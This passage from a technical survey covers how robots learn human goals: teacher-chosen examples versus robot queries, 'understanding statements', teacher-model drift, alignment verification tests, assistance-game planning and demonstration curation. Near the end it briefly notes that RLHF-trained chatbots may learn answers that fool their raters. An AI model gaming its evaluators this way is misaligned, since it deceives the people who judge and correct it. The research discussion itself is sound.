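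Researchers still use and develop these rules. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) works on the information-based approach because human demonstrations can be costly to obtain. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, August 2026, for a 2027 conference) uses a form of volume removal to represent querying in general. If answers were error-free, information gain would pick the same kind of question, one that splits the possibilities evenly. But the methods have not moved far beyond small tasks. In Mirenzi and Admoni's study with people, the robot learned where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, and its reward had nine hand-designed features.

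### Why a question yields at most one bit

Suppose the teacher never errs, and a share m of the robot's belief predicts that she will prefer the first route. If she does, only that share survives, and the robot gains −log₂ m bits. Halving the possibilities is worth one bit, and removing three quarters of them is worth two. The robot expects her to choose the first route with probability m, so its expected gain is

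−m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m)

This is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only when m is one half. The table shows why lopsided questions don't help.

| Share that predicts the less likely answer | Bits from that answer | Bits from the other answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 2.00 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

An answer the robot doesn't expect teaches it a lot. The teacher can deliberately pick a pair that will produce such an answer because she already knows how she will answer. The robot can't, because it has to pick the pair before it learns her answer.

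In the coffee example, suppose the robot thinks the rug weight is somewhere between −18 and −2, with every value equally likely. The true weight is −4. The robot's best question compares the short route over the rug with a detour of 22 bare squares, because the two routes are equally good at a weight of −10, the middle of the range. The woman prefers the short route, so the weight must be above −10, which rules out half of the range.

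If she chooses the pair herself, she can compare the short route with a detour of only 14 squares, which is equally good at a weight of −6. She still prefers the short route. Her answer leaves the range from −6 to −2 and removes three quarters of the possibilities. The robot could have asked the same question, but it would have seen only a one-in-four chance of getting this answer, so the expected gain from asking it would have been 0.81 bits.

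The teacher can convey more than two bits. A detour of 12 squares would convey 2.4 bits, because it would leave only the range from −5 to −2. As Mirenzi and Admoni point out, she can also always remove at least half of the possibilities if she can construct any pair. When a cut passes exactly through the true weights, they lie on its edge, so she can discard whichever side is larger.

The gap is widest when the robot needs a precise answer. Finding the cut-off point on a line from 0 to 1 to within one thousandth takes on the order of a thousand random examples. A learner that chooses its own questions needs about ten, since each answer can halve the remaining range and 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A teacher still needs only two examples, as Singla and Zhu note in *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2017).

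If the cut-off is 0.37, the teacher can first show that 0.3705 is above it, which rules out 63% of the line and gives the learner 1.4 bits of information. She can then show that 0.3695 is below it, which narrows what remains to 1/370 of its length and gives another 8.5 bits. Her two examples provide the same ten bits as the learner's ten questions.

The one-bit limit applies only to questions with two possible answers. The limit is log₂ K bits if the robot offers K routes, and 2 bits if it asks which of four actions she would take. A whole demonstration can reveal far more. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) adds questions about features to the comparisons. These questions sped up learning in simulation, and participants in a laboratory study of driving style preferred the robot that had asked them.

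### How large the gap is in practice

Mirenzi and Admoni compared the two approaches in simulation, using rewards with 10 to 30 features. They measured *alignment*, which is 1 when all the weights the robot considers possible point in the same direction as the true ones. To reach an average alignment of 0.8, a robot that asked questions needed about 1.6 rounds per feature, while a robot with an ideal teacher needed about 0.8. With 20 features, that is about 32 questions compared with 16 lessons.

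They also proved that the number of bits needed grows in proportion to the number of features, whoever chooses the examples. But their formula gives a minimum of only about 4 bits for 20 features at this alignment, so it explains the growth but not the number of rounds.

Halving the number of examples is a much smaller saving than on the line, where the teacher needed only a fifth as many. One reason is that an alignment of 0.8 isn't very precise. If comparisons are error-free and the teacher can choose any pairs, she can in principle enclose the true weights as tightly as she likes with one pair per feature, while a querying robot needs more questions for each gain in precision. The saving should therefore be larger for tasks that need precise weights, but the simulation doesn't test this.

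The simulation also gives the teacher some advantages. She knows the robot's beliefs exactly, makes no mistakes, and can use any comparison, even one that no two real routes would produce. Mirenzi and Admoni's experiment with 101 people included two sets of rounds in which the robot chose the questions, but the paper doesn't analyse them, so it can't show whether a robot also learns faster when a person chooses the examples than when it chooses the questions itself.

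When the answers are demonstrations, the gap can nearly disappear. Brown and Niekum compared three query rules with their set-cover algorithm, which is given the true reward, on 100 random 10×10 grids with ten features. For each query, the robot chose a starting state and received a whole optimal route from there. The three rules performed about equally well at first. Later, the entropy rule did no better than random questions, while the information and risk rules continued to improve. The risk rule performed nearly as well as the set-cover algorithm.

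These results are consistent with the one-bit limit because, once the robot has picked a starting state, the demonstration supplies many inequalities that the robot doesn't need to predict. The set-cover algorithm is only a rough benchmark, because its greedy choices may not be the best possible and are designed to cover constraints rather than to reduce regret as early as possible.

### When the learner should choose

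The teacher's advantage depends on knowing what the robot believes. In Zayanov and colleagues' driving simulator, a teacher with an outdated estimate of the robot did worse than one that chose at random. An outdated estimate doesn't always cancel the advantage. In Mirenzi and Admoni's simulation, four teachers who took turns without seeing each other's lessons still needed only about 1.1 rounds per feature. A robot that chooses its own questions avoids the problem because it evaluates each question against its own beliefs. It can also tell when it has learned enough, whereas many of the people who taught Sena and Howard's robot stopped too soon.

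A teacher also has to know her goal precisely enough to build examples around it. The woman may be sure that she would take a detour of six squares but would prefer the short route to a detour of 22. The most informative pairs are close to the detour length at which her preference switches, and she may never have thought about what that length is. A robot can find it by asking her to compare one pair of routes after another.

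Even people who know the goal may not be able to construct good examples. In Cakmak and Lopes's task with unequal terrain costs, some people knew the costs but got no advice on how to teach. On average, the robot learned slightly less from their examples than it would have from one error-free answer to an evenly balanced question, if the map allowed such a question. On the other three tasks, it would have taken two or three such answers to teach the robot as much as people without advice did.

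Letting the learner ask questions works least well when the answer is nearly always no. Suppose a robot has to put a vase on a shelf one metre long, and only one two-centimetre stretch is acceptable. If it tries spots two centimetres apart, it may need up to fifty questions to find a good one. After the teacher places the vase correctly once, the robot can locate an edge of the stretch to within a millimetre with about five more questions.

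In the "house" experiment, people usually began well but then chose poor examples to show which features mattered. A robot could have asked about those features one at a time, which suggests letting the teacher start and the robot continue. Suh, Zhu and Amershi analysed this kind of shared control for learning categories in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training* and concluded that it works better than leaving every choice to the teacher or the learner alone.

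Rewards can be taught in the same order. A demonstration quickly narrows the possible rewards, as Larian and colleagues found, and comparisons can then decide among those that remain. The teacher still needs to be able to interrupt with her own example, because a robot that can't distinguish rug from bare floor will never ask about the rug.

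## How can the learner's questions and reports improve the teaching?

Even when the robot chooses the questions, the teacher can steer it, because her answers affect what it asks next. Suppose the woman wants her mug and the robot asks whether she wants a saucer. The truthful answer is no, but then the robot might ask about things in the tool drawer. If she says yes, it will probably ask about other things in the same cupboard and soon get to the mug. The robot can help her by telling her what it has already learned.

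### Planning the answers

*Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018) treats the choice of answers as a Markov decision process. The state is the history of questions and answers, an action is an answer, and the robot's learning algorithm determines the next question. The teacher earns reward when the robot goes on to try options close to what she wants. A robot that knows she plans this way can use the familiar noisy model, with answers in place of steps. The value of an answer is then the value of everything the robot will try after it if she keeps answering well. If there are only two options, they have nothing in common, and she never errs, she says yes to the better one and no to the worse one. An ordinary learner has to try both several times, but a learner with this model knows which is better after one answer.

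In simulations, the robot had to find a target word among 100 by asking up to 30 questions about which words were relevant. A teacher who planned her answers helped even a robot that took them literally, and helped more when the robot modelled her planning. But when the robot expected planned answers and got unplanned ones, it did much worse than if it had taken them literally. A robot that allowed for both kinds of teacher did about as well as one that knew which kind it had. Teachers who planned three or four questions ahead did better than those who planned only one ahead.

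Peltola and colleagues then asked ten students and researchers to guide the robot to 20 target words with yes-or-no answers. The robot that allowed for planning by its teacher collected more reward than the literal one, and the difference was significant after 12 questions (p < 0.01). Milli and Dragan's robot got no such benefit from a mixed model of its teachers. Peltola's result doesn't prove that people planned, though, because someone who says yes to any word closer to the target than the last few would give similar answers without thinking about the robot's next question.

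A planned answer can also be false, as with the saucer. *Teaching to Learn* (2020) objects that steering a learner this way doesn't prepare it for future tasks. For example, a robot that takes the yes literally may bring her a saucer tomorrow.

### Adding a contrasting example

Wang, Singla and Chen (2021), in *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples*, keep the answers truthful and let the teacher add an example to each one, either something similar with the opposite answer or something different with the same answer. In the dishwasher example, suppose the robot asks about the steel pan. The woman says that it may go in and adds that the copper pan may not. Her answer alone would eliminate one rule, but adding the copper pan leaves only the right one.

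If the teacher chooses perfectly and may add any example she likes, she and the robot together need at most twice as many examples, counting the robot's questions, as she would need if she chose them all. This is because she can work through her own best list while the robot asks one question per item. For the cut-off point on a line, they need at most four examples instead of the robot's ten questions.

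Choosing the best examples is hard because each added example changes what the robot asks next. A greedy teacher, who always adds the example that eliminates the most possibilities, can do badly. Wang and colleagues construct a case in which the best teacher needs only a few examples, while the greedy one has to show every example she is allowed to. In another of their cases, a robot that asks good questions needs fewer examples without a teacher than with a greedy one.

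Greedy teachers were tested on two sets of insect pictures, one with 200 synthetic images and one with 160 photographs. On average, a greedy teacher who could choose any example always did better than no teacher. When she could choose only from the few pictures most similar to the robot's question, or the few least similar, she usually did worse than no teacher, because her example repeated what the answer had already shown. The teacher helped most when the robot's own questions were poor.

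### Questions that show what the robot knows

A teacher can choose a useful contrast only if she has some idea of what the robot still doesn't know. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) describes teaching as a process in which both sides learn, with the person using the robot's feedback to work out what makes a useful example. The robot's questions provide some of that feedback, but they can mislead her.

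*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot learning to put away dishes. It knows where to stack them but not how high to carry them. Its most informative question is whether the teacher prefers a low route that ends at the stack or a route that stays high throughout and so never reaches the stack. The robot learns from her answer which height she prefers, but the question makes her think it hasn't learned where to stack the dishes.

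The robot could instead show two very similar routes that both end at the stack. She would see what it has learned, but the robot would learn almost nothing from her answer. Habibian and colleagues look for a question that shows her what the robot has learned and also gives it new information. Here, one route stays low and the other starts high and comes down to the stack. The robot learns about height from her answer, and she can see that it knows where the dishes go.

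To find such questions, the robot needs a model of what the person infers from them. Habibian and colleagues summarise the robot's knowledge as a mean and a standard deviation for each feature of the behaviour it would now choose. In the dish example, the distance from the stack has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0, while the height has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. She can't see these numbers, so the robot estimates what she would conclude about them from each possible question.

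In simulations and studies with people, questions chosen only to teach the robot people's preferences, or only to show people what it was learning, were no better than random questions at the other task. With questions chosen for both purposes, the robot learned as fast as with the best existing methods and also kept people informed.

### Correcting what the teacher believes

The robot can also tell the teacher directly what it knows. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2025), in *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners*, proposed a robot that tracks what its teacher believes the robot knows, an ability psychologists call *second-order theory of mind*. The robot would also begin its statements with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if", because a teacher who hears a statement without such a phrase may assume that the robot is certain.

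The same researchers tested a version of this robot in *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026). People taught it a rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as red cards in the first, blue cards in the second and green cards in either. Cards also differ in shape, fill and number, so a teacher has to show that these features don't matter. People tend to keep showing typical red and blue cards instead. The robot compares the person's choices with those that teachers with and without this tendency would make, and estimates what the person now thinks the robot knows.

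If the teacher's picture of the robot seems wrong, the robot makes an *understanding statement*. It might tell her that she seems to want it to know the rule is about colour, but that the rule could still be about shape. It then adds a second statement about something it is unsure of. Two comparison robots had no model of the teacher's beliefs and could only make statements about what they were unsure of. One made two of these statements at the moments when the robot with the full model would have spoken, and the other made two at random moments.

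Callaghan and colleagues analysed data from 30 people, who each taught all three robots. They scored each card by how much information it gave the robot, as a share of what the best available card would have given. After double statements, people chose more informative cards with the full model than with either comparison robot (p < 0.003 for both). For the robot with random timing, this analysis left out the first rounds, when many cards are still highly informative. After single statements, people taught both robots with well-timed feedback better than the one with random timing.

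People tended to need fewer cards to finish successfully with the full model, but the overall difference between the three robots was only marginally significant (p = 0.08), and the time people took didn't differ significantly. They rated the full-model robot's feedback as more useful, at 3.62 compared with 3.14 for each of the others, but they weren't significantly more confident in their teaching. Many said that the robots were equally easy to teach or that they couldn't tell them apart.

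### Measuring teacher-model drift

The teacher's picture of the robot can also be wrong through no fault of her own, because someone else taught it while she was out. Mirenzi and Admoni call the gap between what she thinks the robot knows and what it does know *teacher-model drift*. They measure it in bits:

D = log₂(size of the region she thinks is left / size of the region that is left)

Both are feasible regions. Since the robot treats all the remaining weights as equally likely, D is also the KL divergence between the robot's beliefs and the teacher's estimate of them.

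In the coffee example, suppose the robot's range for the rug weight is −18 to −2, and the woman knows this. While she is out, her son teaches the robot that the weight is above −6. She comes back and compares the short route with a detour of 22 bare squares, which shows that the weight is above −10. The robot then tells her that it already knows she prefers the short route to a detour of 14 squares.

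| Event | Robot's range | Range she thinks it has | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −18 to −2 | −18 to −2 | 0 bits |
| Her son's lesson | −6 to −2 | −18 to −2 | 2 bits |
| Her lesson | −6 to −2 | −10 to −2 | 1 bit |
| The robot's statement | −6 to −2 | −6 to −2 | 0 bits |

She expected her lesson to be worth one bit, but the robot learned nothing from it. The drift still fell, because the lesson narrowed the range in her picture. Mirenzi and Admoni prove an exact rule for each kind of event, as long as nobody makes mistakes and she never credits the robot with more than it knows:

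- A lesson she doesn't see raises the drift by the number of bits the robot learns from it.
- Her own lesson changes the drift by the bits the robot learns minus the bits she expected it to learn.
- A true statement by the robot lowers the drift by the bits it removes from her picture.

Her own lesson can therefore make the drift worse. Suppose, after her son's lesson, she had shown that she prefers a detour of eight squares to the short route, which means the weight must be below −3. She would have expected the robot to learn 0.09 bits from this, but it would have learned 0.42 bits, and the drift would have risen from 2 to 2.32.

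Drift also limits how much of a lesson can go to waste:

bits the robot learns ≥ bits she expects − D

With a detour of 12 squares, she would have expected the robot to learn 2.4 bits, but it would have learned only 0.4, a loss of the full 2 bits. The limit is of little use when D is large. If several people have taught the robot about different things, D may be much larger than what she expects it to learn from any one lesson, even though most of her lesson is still new to the robot.

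### Two kinds of understanding statement

Mirenzi and Admoni's robot makes statements in the same form as the teacher's lessons, by showing two routes or arrangements and marking the one it believes she prefers. It can choose the pair in two ways. A *mean statement* summarises the robot's average belief, regardless of what she thinks. A *ToM-2 statement*, named after second-order theory of mind, rules out as much as possible from her picture of the robot's beliefs without contradicting anything the robot still considers possible.

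For example, with two features, the weights amount to a direction on a circle. Suppose the teacher thinks the robot is still considering a range of 180°, but it has narrowed this to 45° at one end. The drift is 2 bits. A mean statement lets her rule out only directions more than 90° from the middle of the robot's range, which leaves 112.5° in her estimate and removes 0.68 bits of drift. A ToM-2 statement lets her rule out all 135° that the robot has ruled out, which removes all 2 bits.

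To choose a ToM-2 statement, the robot has to know what the teacher thinks. It can't observe this, so it keeps an estimate and updates it after each of her lessons and each of its own statements. The estimate is accurate only if she draws the same conclusions from these lessons and statements as the robot does.

### Four teachers and one robot

In the simulation with four teachers, they took turns teaching two rounds at a time. Mirenzi and Admoni also let the robot make one statement at the start of each turn. The table shows how many rounds it took to reach an alignment of 0.8. The totals for 20 features were calculated from the rates.

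| Who chooses the examples | Rounds per feature | Rounds for 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Robot asks the questions | 1.6 | 32 |
| Four teachers, no statements | 1.1 | 22 |
| Four teachers, ToM-2 statements | 0.95 | 19 |
| Teachers who always know what the robot knows | 0.8 | 16 |

ToM-2 statements recovered about half of the loss caused by drift. Mean statements helped with 10 features, but with 20 or more they were no better than making no statements and sometimes slightly worse. The simulated robot made weights less likely without ruling them out completely, so the exact rules for drift didn't apply, but ToM-2 statements still reduced drift the most.

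In the table-setting experiment, each of the 101 participants took turns teaching the robot with a simulated teacher who always knew exactly what the robot knew and whose lessons the participant couldn't see. The participant and the simulated teacher each taught eight rounds per session. In two of the sessions, the robot made a statement before each of the participant's rounds, and the participant had to put it into words before going on. Every participant experienced all the conditions. The table compares ToM-2 statements with the alternatives, where d is the average difference between a participant's scores in two conditions, divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

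| Measure | Against no statements | Against mean statements |
|---|---|---|
| Final alignment | d = 0.30 (p = 0.006) | d = 0.24 (p = 0.018) |
| Regret removed in the person's own rounds | d = 0.24 (p = 0.038) | d = 0.07 (p = 0.476) |

These effects are small. If the differences are normally distributed, a d of 0.30 means that about 62% of people reached a better alignment with ToM-2 statements than without any statements. A d of 0.07 means about 53%, barely above the 50% expected if there were no effect.

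The second row is the better measure of whether the statements improved people's teaching, because the final alignment also depends on the simulated teacher's rounds. By that measure, ToM-2 statements helped more than no statements, but there is no good evidence that they helped more than a simple summary. One possible reason is that the robot in the experiment had only nine features, and in the simulation, mean statements also worked with ten. A larger task might show a clearer difference between the two kinds of statement, but people might also find its statements harder to understand.

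### Robots that guide their teachers

A robot's behaviour can also influence the choice of examples. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) sorts teaching systems by how often the robot learns during a lesson: never, once at the end, after each episode, or at every step. It places 20 published papers on this scale twice, once for when the robot learned and once for what its teacher could see.

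Two of those papers come from Hou, Hindriks and colleagues. In the first, from 2023, the robot learned only after the lesson, but in one condition it moved to a new position between demonstrations. Dallas and colleagues report that teachers in this condition cared more about giving varied demonstrations than teachers whose robot stayed put, and that the robot that moved performed better. In the second, from 2024, one robot collected all its demonstrations before it started learning, while others learned along the way and requested demonstrations when they needed them. Teachers of the robot that collected all its demonstrations first gave more redundant ones and reported a higher mental workload.

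Dallas and colleagues conclude from such cases that the timing of human input matters more than the amount. Their evidence is suggestive at best, because all 20 papers came from one reference list and differ in many ways besides timing.

The review also describes a 2014 study by Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues in which a robot's gaze made it look as if it was learning. People adjusted their demonstrations to the robot, although it wasn't learning. A teacher in this position thinks the robot knows more than it does, which is the one case that Mirenzi and Admoni's rules for drift exclude. She is likely to stop too early, and the robot can't correct her if it has no model of what she believes.

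### Testing whether the lesson worked

The teacher can test whether the robot shares her goals. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for the shortest test that separates robots that share a person's goals from those that don't. A robot passes if every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the person's. The test needs fewer questions than teaching by questions would, because it doesn't have to reveal what a failing robot wants instead.

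For linear rewards, the test checks the same boundaries that SCOT's demonstrations teach, but with strict inequalities, so a robot exactly on a boundary fails. On the six-cell grid, the robot's weights must satisfy w_white < 0 and w_grey < 2.539w_white. The number of questions depends on what she can ask. In the table, k is the number of features and m is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to.

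| She can ask the robot for | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Its weights | 1 |
| The reward of a state | at most k |
| The value of states and actions | at most k(m + 1) |
| Its preference between two routes | 2 on an example map |
| Its action in a state | no number is enough for proof |

The example map is an island with a goal, some land and dangerous water. One question checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the other checks that it would rather walk on land than enter the water. Asking the robot for actions can't prove what it prefers, because a robot that is indifferent between two routes might go round the rug during the test and across it the next day. Asking for actions can still work well in practice. When Brown and colleagues asked robots on random grids what they would do at each step of SCOT's demonstrations, the results were almost always right.

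All these tests assume that the robot acts optimally for some reward built from the same features as the person's. The proofs also require the person's exact weights on those features, which she may not be able to state. Brown and colleagues therefore used a driving simulator to build tests from a person's choices between pairs of routes. With simulated people, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them used only six questions, selected from 100 choices. In a small pilot with real people's choices, the test was right only 72% of the time.

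An ordinary test also covers only the environment it was made for, so a robot with a badly wrong weight for door sills could pass in the kitchen and fail in the next house. Brown and colleagues prove that two questions can be enough to cover every environment with the same states and reward function, even if the available actions and their effects differ. But each question requires the tester to build a special environment and find out what the robot would do in every one of its states.

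## What keeps these methods from practical use?

A program that plans for a human and a robot together has to consider so many combinations that the original method for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning ran out of memory on a cooking game with four possible recipes. Faster planning methods have partly solved this problem. But people still can't state their goals as numbers or spend hours on a lesson, and many robots copy the actions they observe without inferring the goal behind them.

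### Why joint planning grows so fast

Malik and colleagues used this cooking game to measure the problem. The human wants one of several recipes, and the robot doesn't know which. In each round, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. Both earn 1 if the right meal is ready at the end and 0 otherwise.

In the original method, the imaginary coordinator gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every goal she might have. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, so two recipes allow 3² = 9 rules. Combined with the robot's three actions, these rules give 27 choices per round, and every extra recipe triples that number. A two-round plan also needs a follow-up choice for each of the three actions the human might take, so there are 27 × 27³ = 531,441 such plans with two recipes and about 43 million with three.

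Malik and colleagues avoid listing the rules by using the fact that the human knows her own goal. Their algorithm works backwards from the last round, so by the time it reaches an earlier round, it already has the robot's reply to each human action. It can then find her best action for each goal separately:

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a_H of Σ_s′ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) α_{v(a_H)}(s′)

Here α_σ(s) is the total reward from state s if the robot follows plan σ, and s includes the human's goal. The robot's current action is a_R, and v(a_H) is the plan it will follow after seeing the human take a_H. For each robot plan in the office example, this method evaluates three actions for each of eleven goals, or 33 in all, instead of 177,147 rules. Malik and colleagues prove that it still finds the optimal pair of policies. Replacing the maximum with the noisily rational model gives a plan for a human who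 makes mistakes.

The table shows how long both methods took with two ingredients.

| Recipes | Coordinator's choices per round | Original method | Modified method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

The robot's plan still needs a follow-up for every human action, so extra ingredients slow the method down much more than extra recipes do. With two rounds, the robot has 3 × 3³ = 81 possible plans for two ingredients and 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 for three. Adding a third round to the two-ingredient game raises the number to about 1.6 million. For larger games, Malik and colleagues built the same idea into approximate search, which handled seven ingredients. But a game in which a human and a Mars rover took turns moving two squares on a 5×5 grid still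 took up to two hours of computing.

### How much depends on the human

With the faster method, Malik and colleagues could compare joint planning with ordinary IRL, where the human cooks as if she were alone. With three ingredients, the jointly planned pair always made the right meal, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time. They then mixed the two kinds of human and robot in a game with four recipes. The table shows how often each pair made the right meal.

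| Simulated human | Robot expects a perfect teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a perfect performer | Robot expects a noisy performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Noisy teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Perfect performer | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Noisy performer | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

A robot designed for a perfect performer did as well with teachers as the robots designed to learn from teaching. Most of the gain from teaching therefore came from the human's behaviour, which better planning by the robot can't replace. When the human was a noisy performer, every robot made the right meal less than half the time.

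In a pilot study, twelve people cooked with two virtual robots, one of which expected teaching. Overall, people did only marginally better with that robot (p = 0.08), and the advantage was clear only with five recipes, the largest number tested. Ten of the twelve preferred the robot that expected teaching, but the researchers had told them which robot was the "student" and which the "observer", which may have influenced the ratings. Many participants said they behaved the same way with both. Each game lasted only two rounds, and Malik and colleagues note that people may find it harder to teach during longer tasks.

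### Shortcuts and their limits

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider even the faster planning too slow for a robot to do while it works. Their own algorithm reasons through just one round of teaching and interpretation. It takes time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of human actions and robot actions. It finds an optimal pair of policies if the game meets two conditions, which it checks first:

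- Every goal has a signalling action that no other goal shares.
- Signalling costs the human nothing.

The block-building game meets both conditions, but the office game meets neither. Its three actions can't provide separate signals for eleven goals, and a human who slightly prefers staples loses 0.02 by making one of each.

Even in the block-building game, the human may have very little reason to signal. In the model, someone who wants the likely shape starts on top because a literal robot's mistake would then do her less harm. Suppose the robot initially gives the other shape a probability of 0.2, and a correctly finished shape is worth 2 points. Starting on top instead of at the side gains her 0.44 points if she imagines a fairly noisy literal robot (β = 1), but only about 0.0025 if she imagines a reliable one (β = 10). The theory's perfectly rational human acts even on the smaller gain,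 but a real person would hardly notice it.

Probably no efficient algorithm can get close to the best result in every game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a repeated game in which the human's goal can change each round. In the long run, their algorithms guarantee at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This is a worst-case result, so particular games may be much easier.

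Reaching that 63% can also take a long time. The average shortfall per round shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the human and robot share a code beforehand. The robot also has to see the reward after every round, but a kitchen robot usually has no way to measure how pleased someone is.

### Building houses in Minecraft

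*AssistanceZero* handles far larger games by giving up joint planning. In its test task, a person builds a house in the video game Minecraft while an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. The task has an 11×10×10-block building area and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The researchers first fit a model of how people build, then keep it fixed while they train the assistant. Because the modeled person doesn't adapt to the assistant, the assistant faces an ordinary problem of acting under uncertainty.

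A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. The assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong, and it lost a point for each wrong block, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, and uses these predictions to search for good actions. With this assistant, the simulated builder needed 179 actions instead of 245, and the assistant built about a quarter of the house.

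Sixteen people then built houses alone, with AssistanceZero's assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero's assistant than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert.

These results don't show that people taught the assistant. The human model chooses actions based on the state of the building, the goal and what has happened so far, but it doesn't predict what the assistant will conclude. It can only reproduce whatever signalling people did in the 18 recorded sessions used to build it, half of which included a human helper. The clearest exchange of information occurs when the assistant builds a wall too high, the person corrects it by breaking one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removes the others.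 But the person had to break that block anyway, so this isn't evidence that people give up reward to teach.

The study also casts doubt on the noisily rational model that most teaching algorithms use. After three minutes, simulated builders trained to maximise reward had finished about 80% of a house, while real people had finished 25%. These simulated builders predicted people's actions poorly, and the assistants trained with them did worst. The researchers got the best assistants by training them with a human model that combined imitation with planning.

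The paper also proposes using assistance games to train language models. Developers train many chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people judge the system's answers. The raters may reward an answer that fools them, and judging one reply at a time gives the system little reason to ask what the user meant. In the proposed game, the messages would be the actions, a written task would be the goal, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the task was done. The paper doesn't test this proposal. The simulated user would probably teach only as well as the people whose conversations it learned from.

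### A teacher who can't state her goal

The set-cover algorithms need the teacher's true weights as input. The woman with the coffee can walk around the rug without knowing that she gives it a weight of −4. If she knew the number, she could enter it into the robot and skip the lesson. Computing a lesson from known weights is therefore most useful when the learner can't accept the numbers directly, as with a human learner, or when researchers need a benchmark.

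If she guesses the number wrong, a computed lesson can be worse than her ordinary behaviour. In the second room, she would normally carry the cup across the rug, because the short route totals −10 and the way round −12, and the robot would learn the right thing from watching her. But if she enters the rug weight as −6 instead of −4, the program calculates a total of −14 for the short route and demonstrates the way round. The robot then concludes that the weight is −5 or lower, which excludes the true value. If it treats demonstrations as error-free, no later example can bring that value back.

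A teacher can perform a task or answer comparisons without putting numbers on her preferences, but she still has to know what she prefers. Malik and colleagues assigned each participant a recipe, and participants in the AssistanceZero study saw the finished house as a transparent blueprint. Someone planning her own house may not know how high she wants the roof until she sees the walls. Chan and colleagues simulated a human who was still finding out what she liked, which is closer to this situation.

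The woman knows her kitchen well, but she probably has only one, and teaching by demonstration can require several environments. Even in the plain grid world, Larian and colleagues' algorithm used more than four on average. She could move the furniture to create other environments, or the robot could show her pictures of routes through other houses and ask which she prefers. She is even less likely to know which features the robot can detect. If it can't detect rugs, it will misinterpret even a perfectly chosen example.

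### Robots that copy

Many robots don't infer rewards. In *behaviour cloning*, a robot learns to predict what the teacher would do in each situation and then does the same. Suppose the direct way to the table takes four squares, and a detour past the edge of the rug takes eight. The woman goes straight there eight times and makes the detour twice to show that she avoids the rug. An IRL robot learns about the rug from the two detours, but a robot that reproduces her choices in proportion takes the detour on a fifth of its trips, even though it never needs to go near the rug, so its average trip takes 4.8 squares instead of 4.

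Developers of such robots have their own ways to decide which demonstrations are good. *CUPID* (2025) uses *influence functions*, which estimate how a result would change if one training example counted slightly more or less, without training the robot again. The method works like this:

1. Train the robot on all the demonstrations.
2. Let it attempt the task several times and record how well it does.
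3. Estimate how much each demonstration raised or lowered its expected reward.
4. Remove the most harmful demonstrations, or choose the most helpful ones from a new batch.

In simulation and on physical robots, this method consistently identified the demonstrations that affected performance. In the coffee example, removing the two detours would lower the copying robot's average cost from 4.8 to 4, so a perfect estimate would rank them last. But for an IRL robot, the detours would be the only useful demonstrations of the ten. The ranking also depends on the test trips. If the rug blocked the way on some of them, the detours would show the copying robot what to do, and their scores could rise.

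*Quality over Quantity* (2026) scores each demonstration by how much it improves the robot's predictions on a small set of demonstrations of the desired behaviour, rather than by the robot's success. For each step in a demonstration, it counts only the largest effect on any single step in that set, so that averaging doesn't hide a step that helps in only one situation.

Like machine teaching, both methods score an example by its effect on a particular learner, so a skilful demonstration can score badly. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which includes a chapter on CUPID, describes how hard it is to explain why a robot trained only on expert demonstrations would perform poorly. But both methods mostly sort demonstrations that people have already given, so they don't help a teacher decide what to show first. The same work notes that CUPID's scores can be unreliable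 when the robot has made only a few attempts.

A teacher who doesn't know what kind of robot she has can keep it from copying a detour by choosing informative starting points and showing the best route from each, as SCOT does. But a robot that copies may still need more demonstrations. On Brown and Niekum's 9×9 grids, SCOT showed about 17 actions, enough for an IRL learner to work out almost all the rest. A robot that copied each square separately would have had no guidance on the other 64 or so squares. Bharti and colleagues' teaching sets for copying robots can be much smaller, but only because those robots use a known list of features to generalise.

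### The cost of an example

Most of the algorithms count examples, but a teacher also cares about time, effort and safety. A greedy algorithm can account for time by choosing the example that covers the most new constraints per second. Suppose a demonstration takes 40 seconds and adds three constraints, while a comparison takes five seconds and adds one. An algorithm that counts examples would choose the demonstration, even though the comparison adds constraints more than twice as fast. Larian and colleagues' ranking of feedback types on a small budget might change if the budget were measured in minutes.

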